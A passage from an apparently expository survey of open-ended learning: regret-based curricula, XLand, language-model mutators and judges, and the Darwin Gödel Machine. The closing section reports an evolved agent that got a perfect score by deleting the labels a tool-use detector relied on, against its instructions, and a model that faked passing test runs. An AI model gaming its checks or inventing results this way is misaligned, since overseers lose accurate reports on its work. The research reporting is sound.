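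The games also made the minimal criterion harder to write. Random changes can easily make a level unwinnable, for example by walling off the door. PINSKY therefore accepts a level only if an agent making random moves fails on it and a planning program, which simulates possible moves before choosing one, succeeds. In *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (2022), Dharna, Hoover and colleagues removed this check in two runs. Most levels became alike, and the share that agents solved fell back to about what it had been under the original score.

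Dharna and colleagues also examined where successful agents came from in their 2022 experiments. They sorted the levels into types by features such as the number of monsters and the distance to the key, and found that most transfers took place within a type. Yet in the runs with the check in place, between 39 and 75 per cent of the solved levels had involved a transfer from a different type. They conclude that transfers between types are crucial. The figures fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because PINSKY attempts transfers all the time and some levels might have been solved without them.

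Dharna and colleagues found that direct training failed on the late Zelda levels they tested, as it had on POET's late courses. But in Solar Fox, a game about collecting coins while dodging shots, direct training solved the supposedly hard level. POET's advantage therefore depends on the task, and a level that comes late in a run is not necessarily hard.

### Specialists and robustness

Together, the walkers from an Enhanced POET run could cross many kinds of terrain, but each was a specialist. Wang and colleagues tested the walkers from the run's first 80 courses on all 80. Each succeeded on its own course, but most failed on courses that appeared much later, and they often failed on earlier, easier ones too. No walker could handle most of the 80 courses. PINSKY also produced specialists.

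This is unsurprising because, between transfers, a walker practises only on its own course and isn't rewarded for doing well on others. When Wang and colleagues introduced POET, they suggested fixing this by combining several courses into one and scoring a walker on the total, but they didn't test the idea in either of their two papers.

Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021), in *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, ran a more direct test of robustness. At the University of Oslo, they evolved the walkers' neural networks together with the lengths and widths of their leg segments. They compared POET with training on flat ground alone and with a simple hand-made curriculum. The curriculum had five courses, one flat and one each with pits, rough ground, stumps and stairs. Walkers cycled through the courses, spending five generations on each, and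 an obstacle course became harder whenever a walker scored 150 on it.

POET preserved a greater variety of bodies, and its walkers did best on their own courses and on slightly altered versions of them. But walkers from the hand-made curriculum did best on the hardest unfamiliar courses, although they were slow on flat ground, where both other methods beat them. Stensby and colleagues think that the constant rotation among five courses forced these walkers to be careful, because failing on any one course would probably eliminate them.

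The experiment differed from POET in using a different evolutionary method and only the simpler kind of transfer, without the trial training step. Each run took about 1,900 processor hours, roughly a thirtieth of an original POET run, and its courses never became very difficult. A longer run might have narrowed the gap. Still, Stensby and colleagues gave each method the same number of evaluations and tested them all on courses that none of them had selected, so this was a fairer test of robustness than either set of controls from Uber. The result suggests that changing tasks frequently improves an individual's robustness more than keeping a large collection of tasks on which different individuals specialise.

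### A finite world

The Uber researchers predict that even Enhanced POET's count of new solved courses will eventually level off, because a walker with a fixed body can cross only so many kinds of ground. They attribute this limit to the world of obstacle courses and argue that the algorithm would continue in a richer one. The evidence fits their argument but covers only one increase in richness, from a list of obstacles to networks that draw terrain. Whether a much richer world would let POET keep producing new courses is harder to predict, because each new world also needs a score that guides learning and a workable test for levels that are too hard.

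Later work has mostly kept the pairing of agents with tasks but changed how tasks are generated. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025) describes POET as foundational for evolving bodies, controllers and surroundings together, but finds that the area still lacks a unified method. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have also generated changing environments for language-model agents that use software tools. Other researchers kept the walkers and mazes but replaced POET's fixed score limits with regret, an estimate of how much better an agent could do on a course.

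## Choosing training environments by regret, 2020 to 2026

Most of POET's walkers failed on courses unlike their own. From 2020, several groups tried to train a single agent that could cope with any environment in a large space, including ones it had never seen. They call each environment, such as one maze or one stretch of terrain, a "level". One agent can't practise on every level, so researchers need to score levels as well as agents to decide which levels are worth training on.

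The simplest rule, called domain randomisation, picks levels uniformly at random. Another lets an adversary pick the levels where the agent does worst. Much of the work since 2020 instead uses regret, the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the agent's score.

| Level | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
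| Learnable | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

An adversary that minimises the agent's score picks the impossible level, which teaches the agent nothing, while one that maximises regret picks the learnable level, where the agent can still gain 0.6. In principle, regret can therefore replace POET's hand-picked limits of 50 and 300, and it works for any task that has a score.

### PAIRED

Nobody knows the best achievable score on a newly made level. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, a method that estimates this score with a second agent and trains three neural networks together.

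1. An adversary builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and the walls one at a time.
2. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each play several episodes in it.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the adversary and the antagonist to raise this number and the protagonist to lower it.

The adversary gets nothing for a maze with an unreachable goal, because both agents score zero. If the score also rewards speed, the adversary gains most from the easiest maze that the protagonist fails. Suppose an agent that reaches the goal scores 1 minus the fraction of a 250-step limit it used, and the protagonist fails every maze. The antagonist scores 0.92 in a maze it solves in 20 steps and 0.4 in one that takes it 150, so the shorter maze has higher regret. Once the protagonist can solve short mazes,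 the adversary has to build harder ones.

Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy if this contest reaches an equilibrium, where the protagonist can't do better by changing its strategy alone and the adversary and antagonist can't do better by changing theirs together. A minimax regret policy makes the protagonist's largest regret on any level as small as possible.

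Minimising the largest regret can guarantee a policy that succeeds on every solvable level, if such a policy exists. Suppose success always earns between 0.8 and 1, and failure between 0 and 0.1. A policy that fails on any solvable level has a regret of at least 0.7 there, while a policy that succeeds on every solvable level never has a regret above 0.2.

The guarantee holds only if successes score much higher than failures. With the speed-based score above, a slow success scores hardly more than a failure, so the proof does not apply. Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge that agents trained against each other may never reach an equilibrium.

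The protagonist solved a human-designed maze called Labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials and a harder one called Maze in 18 per cent. Agents trained against a score-minimising adversary solved them in 10 and 0 per cent of trials, and agents trained on random levels solved neither.

### Replaying and editing levels

PAIRED's adversary is hard to train because it has to place dozens of objects before it receives a single score. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced PLR, which generates levels at random instead of using an adversary. PLR stores the levels from which the agent seems to have the most left to learn, and each episode uses either a new level or a stored one.

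*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) gives the probability of picking a stored level as (1 − ρ) times the level's share by score plus ρ times its share by staleness, where staleness is how long ago the agent last played the level. With ρ at 0.3, a level with a 10 per cent share by score and a 1 per cent share by staleness has a probability of 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.01, or 7.3 per cent. The rule includes staleness because a level's score goes out of date as the agent learns.

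Two common estimates of regret use the agent's value function, a network that predicts how much reward is still to come. Positive value loss averages how far results exceeded the prediction, counting any shortfall as zero. MaxMC subtracts the current prediction from the highest score the agent has achieved on the level. If the agent once scored 0.9 on the learnable level and now predicts 0.3, MaxMC gives the correct regret of 0.6. But if its best score is 0.3, MaxMC gives zero, even though the true regret is still 0.6.

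The original PLR had no equilibrium guarantee. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) obtained one in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* by training the agent only on replayed levels. The agent still plays new levels, but only so that the system can score them. The guarantee concerns true regret, so in practice it depends on how accurately regret is estimated.

Random generation rarely produces a complicated level that is also solvable. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore added mutation. Its method, ACCEL, starts with empty rooms or nearly flat ground. After the agent has trained on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random edits to it, such as adding a wall or widening a gap. It then runs the agent on the edited level without training and stores the level if its estimated regret is high enough. The levels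 are an evolving population with estimated regret as their fitness function, while reinforcement learning trains the one agent. This works only if small edits usually cause small changes in regret.

| Method | Success on 12 unfamiliar mazes | Average score on six walker terrains |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 62% | 61 |
| PAIRED | 39% | −3 |
| PLR | 71% | 103 |
| ACCEL | 90% | 203 |

ACCEL's agents trained on 15-by-15 grids. On unfamiliar 51-by-51 mazes, they succeeded in 53 per cent of trials, largely by following the left-hand wall, while PLR's agents succeeded in 25 per cent. On 101-by-101 mazes, the rates fell to about 8 per cent for ACCEL and 4 per cent for PLR.

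In a separate test, Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced the edited levels with the same number of new random ones. Success on unfamiliar mazes fell from 79 to 58 per cent, which suggests that the gain came from the edits. They also trained a network to make edits that raised estimated regret, but success with this method was 74 per cent, no better than with random mutation.

To compare ACCEL more closely with POET, the researchers trained agents on POET's own obstacle settings. ACCEL's store accumulated courses that met all three of POET's criteria for "extremely challenging". POET had produced such courses only with transfers between walkers. But ACCEL's agents succeeded only 12 per cent of the time on newly drawn extremely challenging courses, compared with 1 per cent for PLR's.

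Parker-Holder and colleagues also tested ACCEL's agents on six courses that POET had solved. The agents' average success ranged from 0 to 12 per cent, but they met a new arrangement of obstacles in every episode, while POET's walkers had practised on a fixed one. POET's walkers probably still did better on their own courses, as Parker-Holder and colleagues expect.

ACCEL needed far less computation than POET. Parker-Holder and colleagues say in one place that it used under 0.05 per cent of POET's simulated experience, and in another that it used under 0.5 per cent. The larger figure fits POET's settings. Twenty courses, 512 episodes per update, up to 2,000 steps per episode and 25,200 iterations make at most 516 billion training steps, and ACCEL used 2.07 billion, or 0.4 per cent of that. ACCEL also ran on one graphics processor, whereas POET used 256 processor cores for ten days.

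Choosing environments by regret was not the only source of this saving. ACCEL also trained one agent instead of 20, and it replaced evolution strategies with PPO, which can learn from individual steps.

### How well the estimates track regret

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked whether the usual estimates of regret actually measure it. They used JaxNav, a simulated wheeled robot that navigates by laser range readings, and collected 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, whereas true regret should fall. Positive value loss was weakly higher on levels the robot sometimes solved, but it was also high on many levels the robot had mastered.

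They suspect the error comes from the value function. The robot sees only its surroundings, so the value function predicts its score poorly. If the robot always scores 1 on a level but the predicted score is 0.5, MaxMC gives a regret of 0.5, almost as much as on the learnable level.

As a replacement they used p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. Tzannetos and colleagues had proposed this score in 2023 for choosing among a fixed set of tasks. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the best result achievable on the level. The first factor is the chance of a success to learn from, and the second is the room for improvement. The score is 0 if the agent always fails or always succeeds, 0.21 if it succeeds 30% of the time, and at its maximum of 0.25 if it succeeds half the time.

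Their method, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), regularly runs the agent on thousands of random levels and trains it on those with the highest p(1 − p). The table compares the levels SFL selected with those PLR and ACCEL stored, averaged over training.

| Levels | Average success rate | Average p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored by PLR, using positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| Stored by ACCEL, using positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
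| All random levels that SFL sampled | 69% | 0.01 |
| Levels that SFL selected | 59% | 0.22 |

By this measure, the stored levels were no more useful than random ones, and the agents had already mastered most of them.

The theory behind regret still held. If a level is solvable and only success counts, the best score is 1 and the regret is exactly 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate. Rutherford and colleagues found that this score worked as well as p(1 − p) on levels they knew to be solvable. It did badly when they included unsolvable levels, because 1 − p is highest where success is impossible.

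The new score also has weaknesses. A solvable level that the agent solves 2 per cent of the time has a regret of 0.98, but its p(1 − p) is about 0.02, the same as for a level the agent solves 98 per cent of the time. SFL therefore neglects the hardest solvable levels until the agent starts to solve them by other means. It also has no equilibrium guarantee. If a coin toss decided the outcome of a level, p(1 − p) would stay at its maximum even though the agent had nothing to learn, so Rutherford and colleagues limit the method to predictable tasks that end in success or failure.

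Researchers have since used both approaches. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses p(1 − p). Mead, Lacerda and colleagues kept regret in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), but proposed a new estimate of it that better identifies challenging levels. They also gave the level generator more frequent feedback, which eases PAIRED's earlier difficulty, and report that the combination helps most in large environments.

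### XLand and AdA

DeepMind tested adaptive curricula on a much larger scale in XLand, a family of three-dimensional worlds with simulated physics. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built each task from a landscape, other players and a goal, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent earned 1 point for every step in which its goal was met, up to 900.

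XLand plays ten episodes of each proposed task instead of estimating regret. It accepts the task if the agent rarely scores very high and usually beats a player that moves at random, and if the random player does badly. These tests resemble POET's score limits, but evolution sets the thresholds. Several agents train at once, each with its own thresholds. A copy of an agent that does better on a separate set of validation tasks replaces a worse one, and the copy's thresholds then mutate. Stooke and colleagues found that this method worked much better than sampling tasks uniformly.

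General ability was hard to measure because the best possible score varies greatly between tasks. Stooke and colleagues divided each score by the best score that a mixture of their trained agents had achieved on that task. They then compared agents by their normalized scores at every percentile of tasks from the worst up to the median. One agent counted as better only if it Pareto-dominated the other, meaning it scored at least as high at every one of these percentiles and higher at one or more.

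Suppose one agent scores 1 on 45 per cent of tasks and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.3 on everything. The specialist has the higher average, 0.45 against 0.3, but it scores 0 at every percentile up to the median, where the generalist scores 0.3, so the generalist counts as better.

The test set had 11,746 tasks that the agents never trained on. The final agent could play versions of hide and seek and capture the flag without having practised them. It also earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve, but this is a low bar, since reward on a single step out of 900 is enough. The normalised scores are stricter, although a score of 1 means only that an agent matched the best agents DeepMind had trained.

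Its successor, AdA, was instead tested on how quickly it improves over several attempts at an unfamiliar task. Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, found that AdA improved with more attempts on over 80 per cent of a large set of test tasks. On most of 30 separate hand-written tasks, it also improved at least as quickly as human players did. This is better evidence of generality than a score on the first attempt, because the agent has to discover what a new task requires. But the tasks still came from the same family of worlds and used the same kinds of objects and rules.

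### Tasks and worlds made by AI models

Language models can now write their own training tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both sets and solves programming puzzles. It writes a short program with an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or reconstruct the program from examples. The system rejects programs that fail to run, use unsafe operations or give different outputs on different runs.

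The model receives no reward for setting a puzzle that it always or never solves, and otherwise receives 1 − p, where p is its solve rate. Running the program supplies a correct answer, so every accepted puzzle is solvable and 1 − p is the model's regret. The method therefore needs little computation to find regret, which Rutherford and colleagues could obtain only by checking that their levels were solvable. But running the program doesn't show whether a puzzle teaches the model anything useful outside programming puzzles, and some later systems use a language model to judge that.

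For agents with bodies, the equivalent step is to generate the worlds they train in. *Imagined Autocurricula* applies the replay rule inside a learned model of an environment instead of a hand-written simulator. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 produces a three-dimensional world from a description and updates it as someone moves through it. DeepMind has placed its game-playing agent, SIMA 2 (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025), in such worlds. SIMA 2 is built on the language model Gemini and can teach itself new skills in an unfamiliar game, with Gemini setting the tasks and scoring the attempts.

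Generated worlds remove XLand's limit on objects and rules, but they make scoring harder. A hand-written simulator records facts such as whether the agent is holding a purple sphere. A generated world consists only of images, so another model has to judge whether the agent succeeded by looking at them. If that model makes mistakes, training can favour behaviour that only looks successful, as happened with earlier misspecified fitness functions.

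### Comparisons with random sampling

Random sampling has proved a stronger baseline than it appeared in 2020. Dennis and colleagues reported that agents trained with it never solved the Labyrinth maze, while agents trained with PAIRED solved it 40 per cent of the time. Two years later, Parker-Holder and colleagues found that both methods produced agents that solved Labyrinth 45 per cent of the time, and that random sampling did much better than PAIRED on average.

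Part of the explanation may be that what counts as a "random" level depends on the generator. In a small world of lava squares, Parker-Holder and colleagues tried two ways of drawing random levels. One chose the number of lava squares first, with every number from 0 to 20 equally likely, and the other produced mostly middling numbers. On test levels with ten lava squares, switching to the first method raised random sampling's success rate from 12 to 33 per cent, while PLR's fell from 35 to 30. The better choice of random levels removed PLR's advantage, although these figures are uncertain because they rest on five training runs.

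Rutherford and colleagues tuned the learning algorithm for random sampling and then used the same settings for every method, which made random sampling harder to beat. On the standard hand-designed mazes, most methods did about equally well, whereas ACCEL had a clear lead in 2022. In a version of JaxNav with four robots, SFL beat random sampling, but PLR and ACCEL did not.

Averages can also hide differences in robustness. To measure robustness, Rutherford and colleagues ran each agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, then retested it on the small percentage where it did worst. With one robot, all methods had similar averages overall, but SFL was clearly better on the worst levels. SFL also did better on the worst mazes, though not when the mazes had few walls. Choosing levels therefore seems to help most when useful ones are rare, as on the hard walker terrain, where ACCEL's score was more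 than three times that of random sampling.

The most recent comparisons use Kinetix, which generates physics puzzles from shapes, joints and thrusters. SFL was the best method there, but its progress stopped within ten billion steps. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) kept SFL's rule for choosing levels but ran 512 times as many simulations in parallel. Each update to the policy then drew on much more data, and performance kept rising for up to a trillion steps. The original plateau occurred because the updates had become too large and noisy to improve the policy, but a plateau like that could easily be mistaken for a sign that the agent had learned all it could from the environment.

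Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, found related problems with PLR on Kinetix. PLR earned higher returns than random sampling after two billion steps, but on the largest puzzles it kept prioritizing levels that had high estimated regret but that the agent could hardly ever solve. Meanwhile, the network's weights kept growing, and its value function got worse at ranking outcomes, which the regret estimate relies on it to do.

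They then limited the size of the weights and changed how the network learns to predict value, but kept the same rules for choosing levels. This improved results with PLR, SFL and ACCEL, but also with random sampling. When they extended PLR's training on the smallest puzzles to five billion steps, the ordinary agent's returns declined while the stabilised agent's kept rising. A comparison of two curricula can therefore depend on how long the agents train and how stable their networks remain.

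## Language models as mutators and judges, 2022 to 2026

ACCEL can edit mazes at random because a maze with one more wall is usually still a maze. Most random changes to an ordinary computer program break it, so Ray had to design a special language for Tierra. From 2022 researchers began to use language models to propose the changes, since code models are trained on examples of how programmers edit programs. They also used language models to decide which results are interesting and to write reward functions, both of which designers had done before. By 2025 some of the evolving programs were themselves language-model agents that edited their own code.

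### Mutations that usually still run

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to mutate programs. The model was trained on code changes paired with the short messages programmers wrote to describe them. The system picked a vague message, such as "made changes to the code", at random from a fixed list, and the model edited the program to fit it (*Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games*, 2023). The messages didn't specify what to improve, but the model's edits resembled ones a person might make.

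"Evolution through Large Models" (2022) used a language model to mutate Python programs that build walking creatures in Sodarace, a simulator the model had not seen in training. MAP-Elites selected which programs to keep, and the method produced hundreds of thousands of working ones. The researchers then used these programs to train a second model to write a walker suited to a given terrain, a task for which no training data had existed.

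A model without this special training can do the same job. In *Language Model Crossover* (2023), the prompt contains several existing programs, and the model continues with another in the same style. The Sodarace version starts from seven programs and sorts creatures into cells by height, width and mass. At each step, it picks filled cells at random, puts the best program from each into the prompt, runs the model's output and scores the resulting creature by the distance it travels. Prompts with more examples generally worked better.

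Mutations written by language models have a bias that random ones lack. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly seen language models push evolving programs towards particular structures. It also points out that Lehman, Jain and colleagues already relied on a quality diversity method to keep their programs varied. A model may therefore explore a smaller range of working code, even if it spends fewer attempts on broken code. Using a model to mutate programs also does not change the fitness function. In both Sodarace experiments, a person had decided to reward distance.

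### A model as the judge of what is interesting

A task can be new and learnable without being worth learning. For example, a walking agent could keep inventing dance steps. Because it is hard to define what makes a task interesting, *OMNI* (2023) proposes letting a language model decide, since it has learned something about what people find interesting from their writing.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends this to tasks that a model writes as code. The loop runs as follows.

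1. The system takes a small batch of related tasks from its archive and shows them to a language model as stepping stones.
2. The model proposes a new task and writes the program for a simulated environment in which an agent can attempt it.
3. The system finds the archived tasks most similar to the new one.
4. A language model judges whether the new task is interesting beside these, for instance because it is surprising or worthwhile. The system drops it if not.
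5. An agent trains on the accepted task, which joins the archive and can inspire later ones.

The separate judgement in step 4 is useful because the whole archive doesn't fit into one prompt, and because models are often better at recognising a good idea than at producing one. Like novelty search, the method uses an archive and nearest neighbours, but it replaces the distance formula with a model's judgement, so the designer no longer has to choose a behaviour description.

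Such a judge can make errors that a search could exploit. It compares descriptions and code, so it may accept a task that sounds new but is trivial because of a bug. The pressure to exploit the judge is weaker than in ordinary evolution as long as nobody trains the task-writing model to win its approval. But accepted tasks serve as examples for later ones, so a kind of task that the judge wrongly accepts can still multiply.

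Language models can also write reward functions. Eureka, a 2023 system by Ma and colleagues, prompts a model to write one as code, trains a simulated robot with it, then gives the model the training results and prompts it for a better version. People still supply the measure used to compare the trained robots. Eureka searches for reward functions that train robots to score well on this measure, so it inherits any loophole in the measure.

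A later experiment shows why the search can be worthwhile. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, evolved agents that write rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, then had to write one for a new goal, raising the robot's torso as high as possible. Rewarding torso height directly scored 0.348. The evolved agents' rewards scored a median of 0.372 over five runs, and almost all made the robot jump. Agents from a hand-adapted version of an earlier method often wrote rewards that only made the robot stand tall. Height is a deceptive reward because standing up straighter raises the score at once, while a clumsy first attempt at jumping may not. A reward designed for training can avoid this problem even though the final measure stays the same.

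### Picbreeder without people

The original Picbreeder depended on people to recognise promising pictures. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced those people with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, but kept the site's method of drawing and breeding pictures. Most runs used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In each session, an agent sees 100 pictures from the shared archive, including the top-rated, the newest and some chosen at random. It branches from one of them or starts from scratch. In each of the next 20 generations, it chooses parents from 15 pictures, and at the end it publishes one picture with a title. Fresh copies of the model rate the published pictures from 1 to 5. Ten agents worked in parallel, each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated each condition six times.

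The agents found recognisable objects, including a car and skulls, but they explored differently from people. They kept branching from the same favourites, often published dozens of near-copies, and moved in smaller steps. One human line of descent went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while the agents reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a summary by the company that employs several of the researchers, suggests that people are better at noticing a lucky accident and building on it.

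Earle and colleagues measured how closely the images in each archive matched 1,824 everyday things ("object match"), and how much the images and their captions varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the captions. "Tree balance" is low when most images descend from only a few others.

| Condition | Object match | Image variety | Caption variety | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human record | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
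| All choices random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Standard agents, one earlier turn in memory | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| A quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Ten earlier turns in memory | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Whole session in memory, with a request for novelty | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
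| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

The standard agents came close to the human record in depicting objects, but their archives were hardly more varied than random ones. Replacing a quarter of their selections with random ones made the pictures more varied, but the agents kept branching from the same few pictures. More randomness made the pictures harder to recognise.

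Memory helped only in small amounts. Agents without memory published duplicates because they couldn't tell that they were repeating themselves. With ten turns of memory, several runs filled up with nearly identical pictures of soda cans seen from above. Earle and colleagues suspect that the agents were reinforcing their own earlier choices. Agents with full memory recovered, but they were also told not to publish redundant pictures, and that instruction may explain the recovery more than the memory does.

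A language model wrote 1,000 personality traits, such as a fondness for fractals or for the smell of campfire smoke, and each session drew one at random. When there were only ten traits, agents kept to separate parts of the archive. One agent looking for the colour of terracotta published many almost identical reddish squares. With 1,000 traits, an agent rarely found its own kind of picture in the sample, so it had to build on another agent's.

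The 1,000-trait runs beat the human record on caption variety, but this result is suspect. Unreadable grey patterns made up 10 to 20 per cent of those archives and were almost absent elsewhere. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial images, which cause a network to detect things that aren't there. The captioning model apparently described similar noise in many different ways, which raised the score. They have not tested this explanation, but it fits a familiar pattern in which search produces results that exploit flaws in a measure. In this case it happened even though the runs did not select for caption variety.

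The replication is also less free of objectives than Sakana AI's summary implies. The agents were instructed to evolve images resembling familiar objects, which is a broad objective and matches the first measure in the table. It is not clear that newer models solve the problem, since Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushroom shapes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In these systems the language model edits something else, such as a walker or a picture. An agent that writes software could also edit itself. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an ideal version called the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for practical AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

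Each agent in the system consists of a language model and the Python code that gives it tools and organises its work. The first agent had only two tools, one to run commands and one to view or overwrite whole files.

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
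3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on programming tasks.
5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however low its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

The tasks came from two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. In SWE-bench, an agent tries to fix reported faults in real software projects, and it succeeds if its changes pass tests it can't see. Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in several programming languages.

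The chance of becoming a parent depends on an agent's score a, between 0 and 1, and on n, the number of its children that can still edit code. It is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The first factor favours high scorers, and the second favours agents that have had few working children. Suppose the archive holds three agents.

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight w | Chance of selection |
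|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |
| B | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| C | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |

The system is more likely to pick agent C than B, the best agent, because it has already tried four changes to B. Even A has a real chance of being picked. In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the final best agent scored lower than their parents, as did some ancestors of the organisms that performed EQU in Avida.

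Testing is expensive (about $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks), so the system tests weak agents less. Every child first gets ten tasks. If it shows that it can edit code, it gets another 50. Only an agent that solves more than 40 per cent of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive gets a further 140. The Polyglot runs had no third stage.

Over 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves a tool that replaces a piece of text in a file instead of the whole file, and learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

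Part of the measured gain is luck. The winning agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about 14 per cent on both. Picking the top scorer out of many on a small set of tasks favours agents that happened to do well on those tasks. The SWE-bench figure is probably somewhat too high as well, because it comes from a subset that also guided selection.

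Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before evolution | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

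Without an archive, the agents barely improved, because one bad change held back every later agent. This version is a weak baseline, since it keeps bad changes that an ordinary search would reject. Always branching from the best agent is a fairer comparison, and the full system still beat it by about ten points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot.

Most of the gain did not require self-improvement in the strict sense, where improved agents make the next modifications. When the first agent made every modification, the score still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 in the full system. The difference may come from improved agents being better at improving agents. In the full system, 51 per cent of children could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent when the first agent made every modification. But the paper reports repeated runs only for the full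 system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

### Transfer and the frozen model

Evolution changed only the code around the language model. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, call this code the scaffold. In their account, changes to a scaffold are quicker to make and easier to undo than changes to a model, but retraining the model builds the gains in more firmly. A good scaffold should also keep working with a different model, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested this.

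| Scaffold evolved on | Tested on | Model inside | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

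The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench transferred well, even to a benchmark that was not used to select it. This is good evidence that selection produced generally useful tools. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well: it more than doubled the score of o3-mini, the model used in its own tests, but added only about one point to either version of Claude. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count these small gains as generalisation too, but much of the Polyglot improvement more likely made up for weaknesses particular to o3-mini.

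The last rows also show how much the frozen model matters. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first agent scored 32.0 per cent on Polyglot before any evolution, slightly more than 80 iterations of evolution had achieved with o3-mini. All these scores date from 2025 and come from models that newer ones have since surpassed, so they are useful for comparing versions of the method but are weak evidence of how well current agents write software.

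### A perfect score without a solution

The researchers gave the proposing model the benchmark's hidden tests along with the record of each failure, so the answers could have ended up in an agent's code. They inspected the changes and found no sign of this. But when they gave the system a different goal, an agent exploited the way it was scored.

The researchers wanted to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from faking tool use. During long tasks, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary test run with passing results, without running anything. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add hidden labels to the record of every real tool use. If the same labels appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. Agents scored up to 2 points for avoiding this and for using tools properly.

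One agent reached 1.67 through real improvements, such as removing imaginary tool results from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but its imaginary tool use continued. It had stopped adding the labels the detector searched for, although its instructions forbade changing them.

Fitness was misspecified here in the same way as in the case of the program that deleted the stored answers it was being marked against. The researchers hid the scoring code from the agents during self-modification, and report that such exploits were more common when it was visible. But this did not protect the evidence the scoring code relied on, which came from code the agent could edit. The exploit was easy to spot in the record of changes, but someone had to read the record to find it.

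### Judging an agent by its descendants

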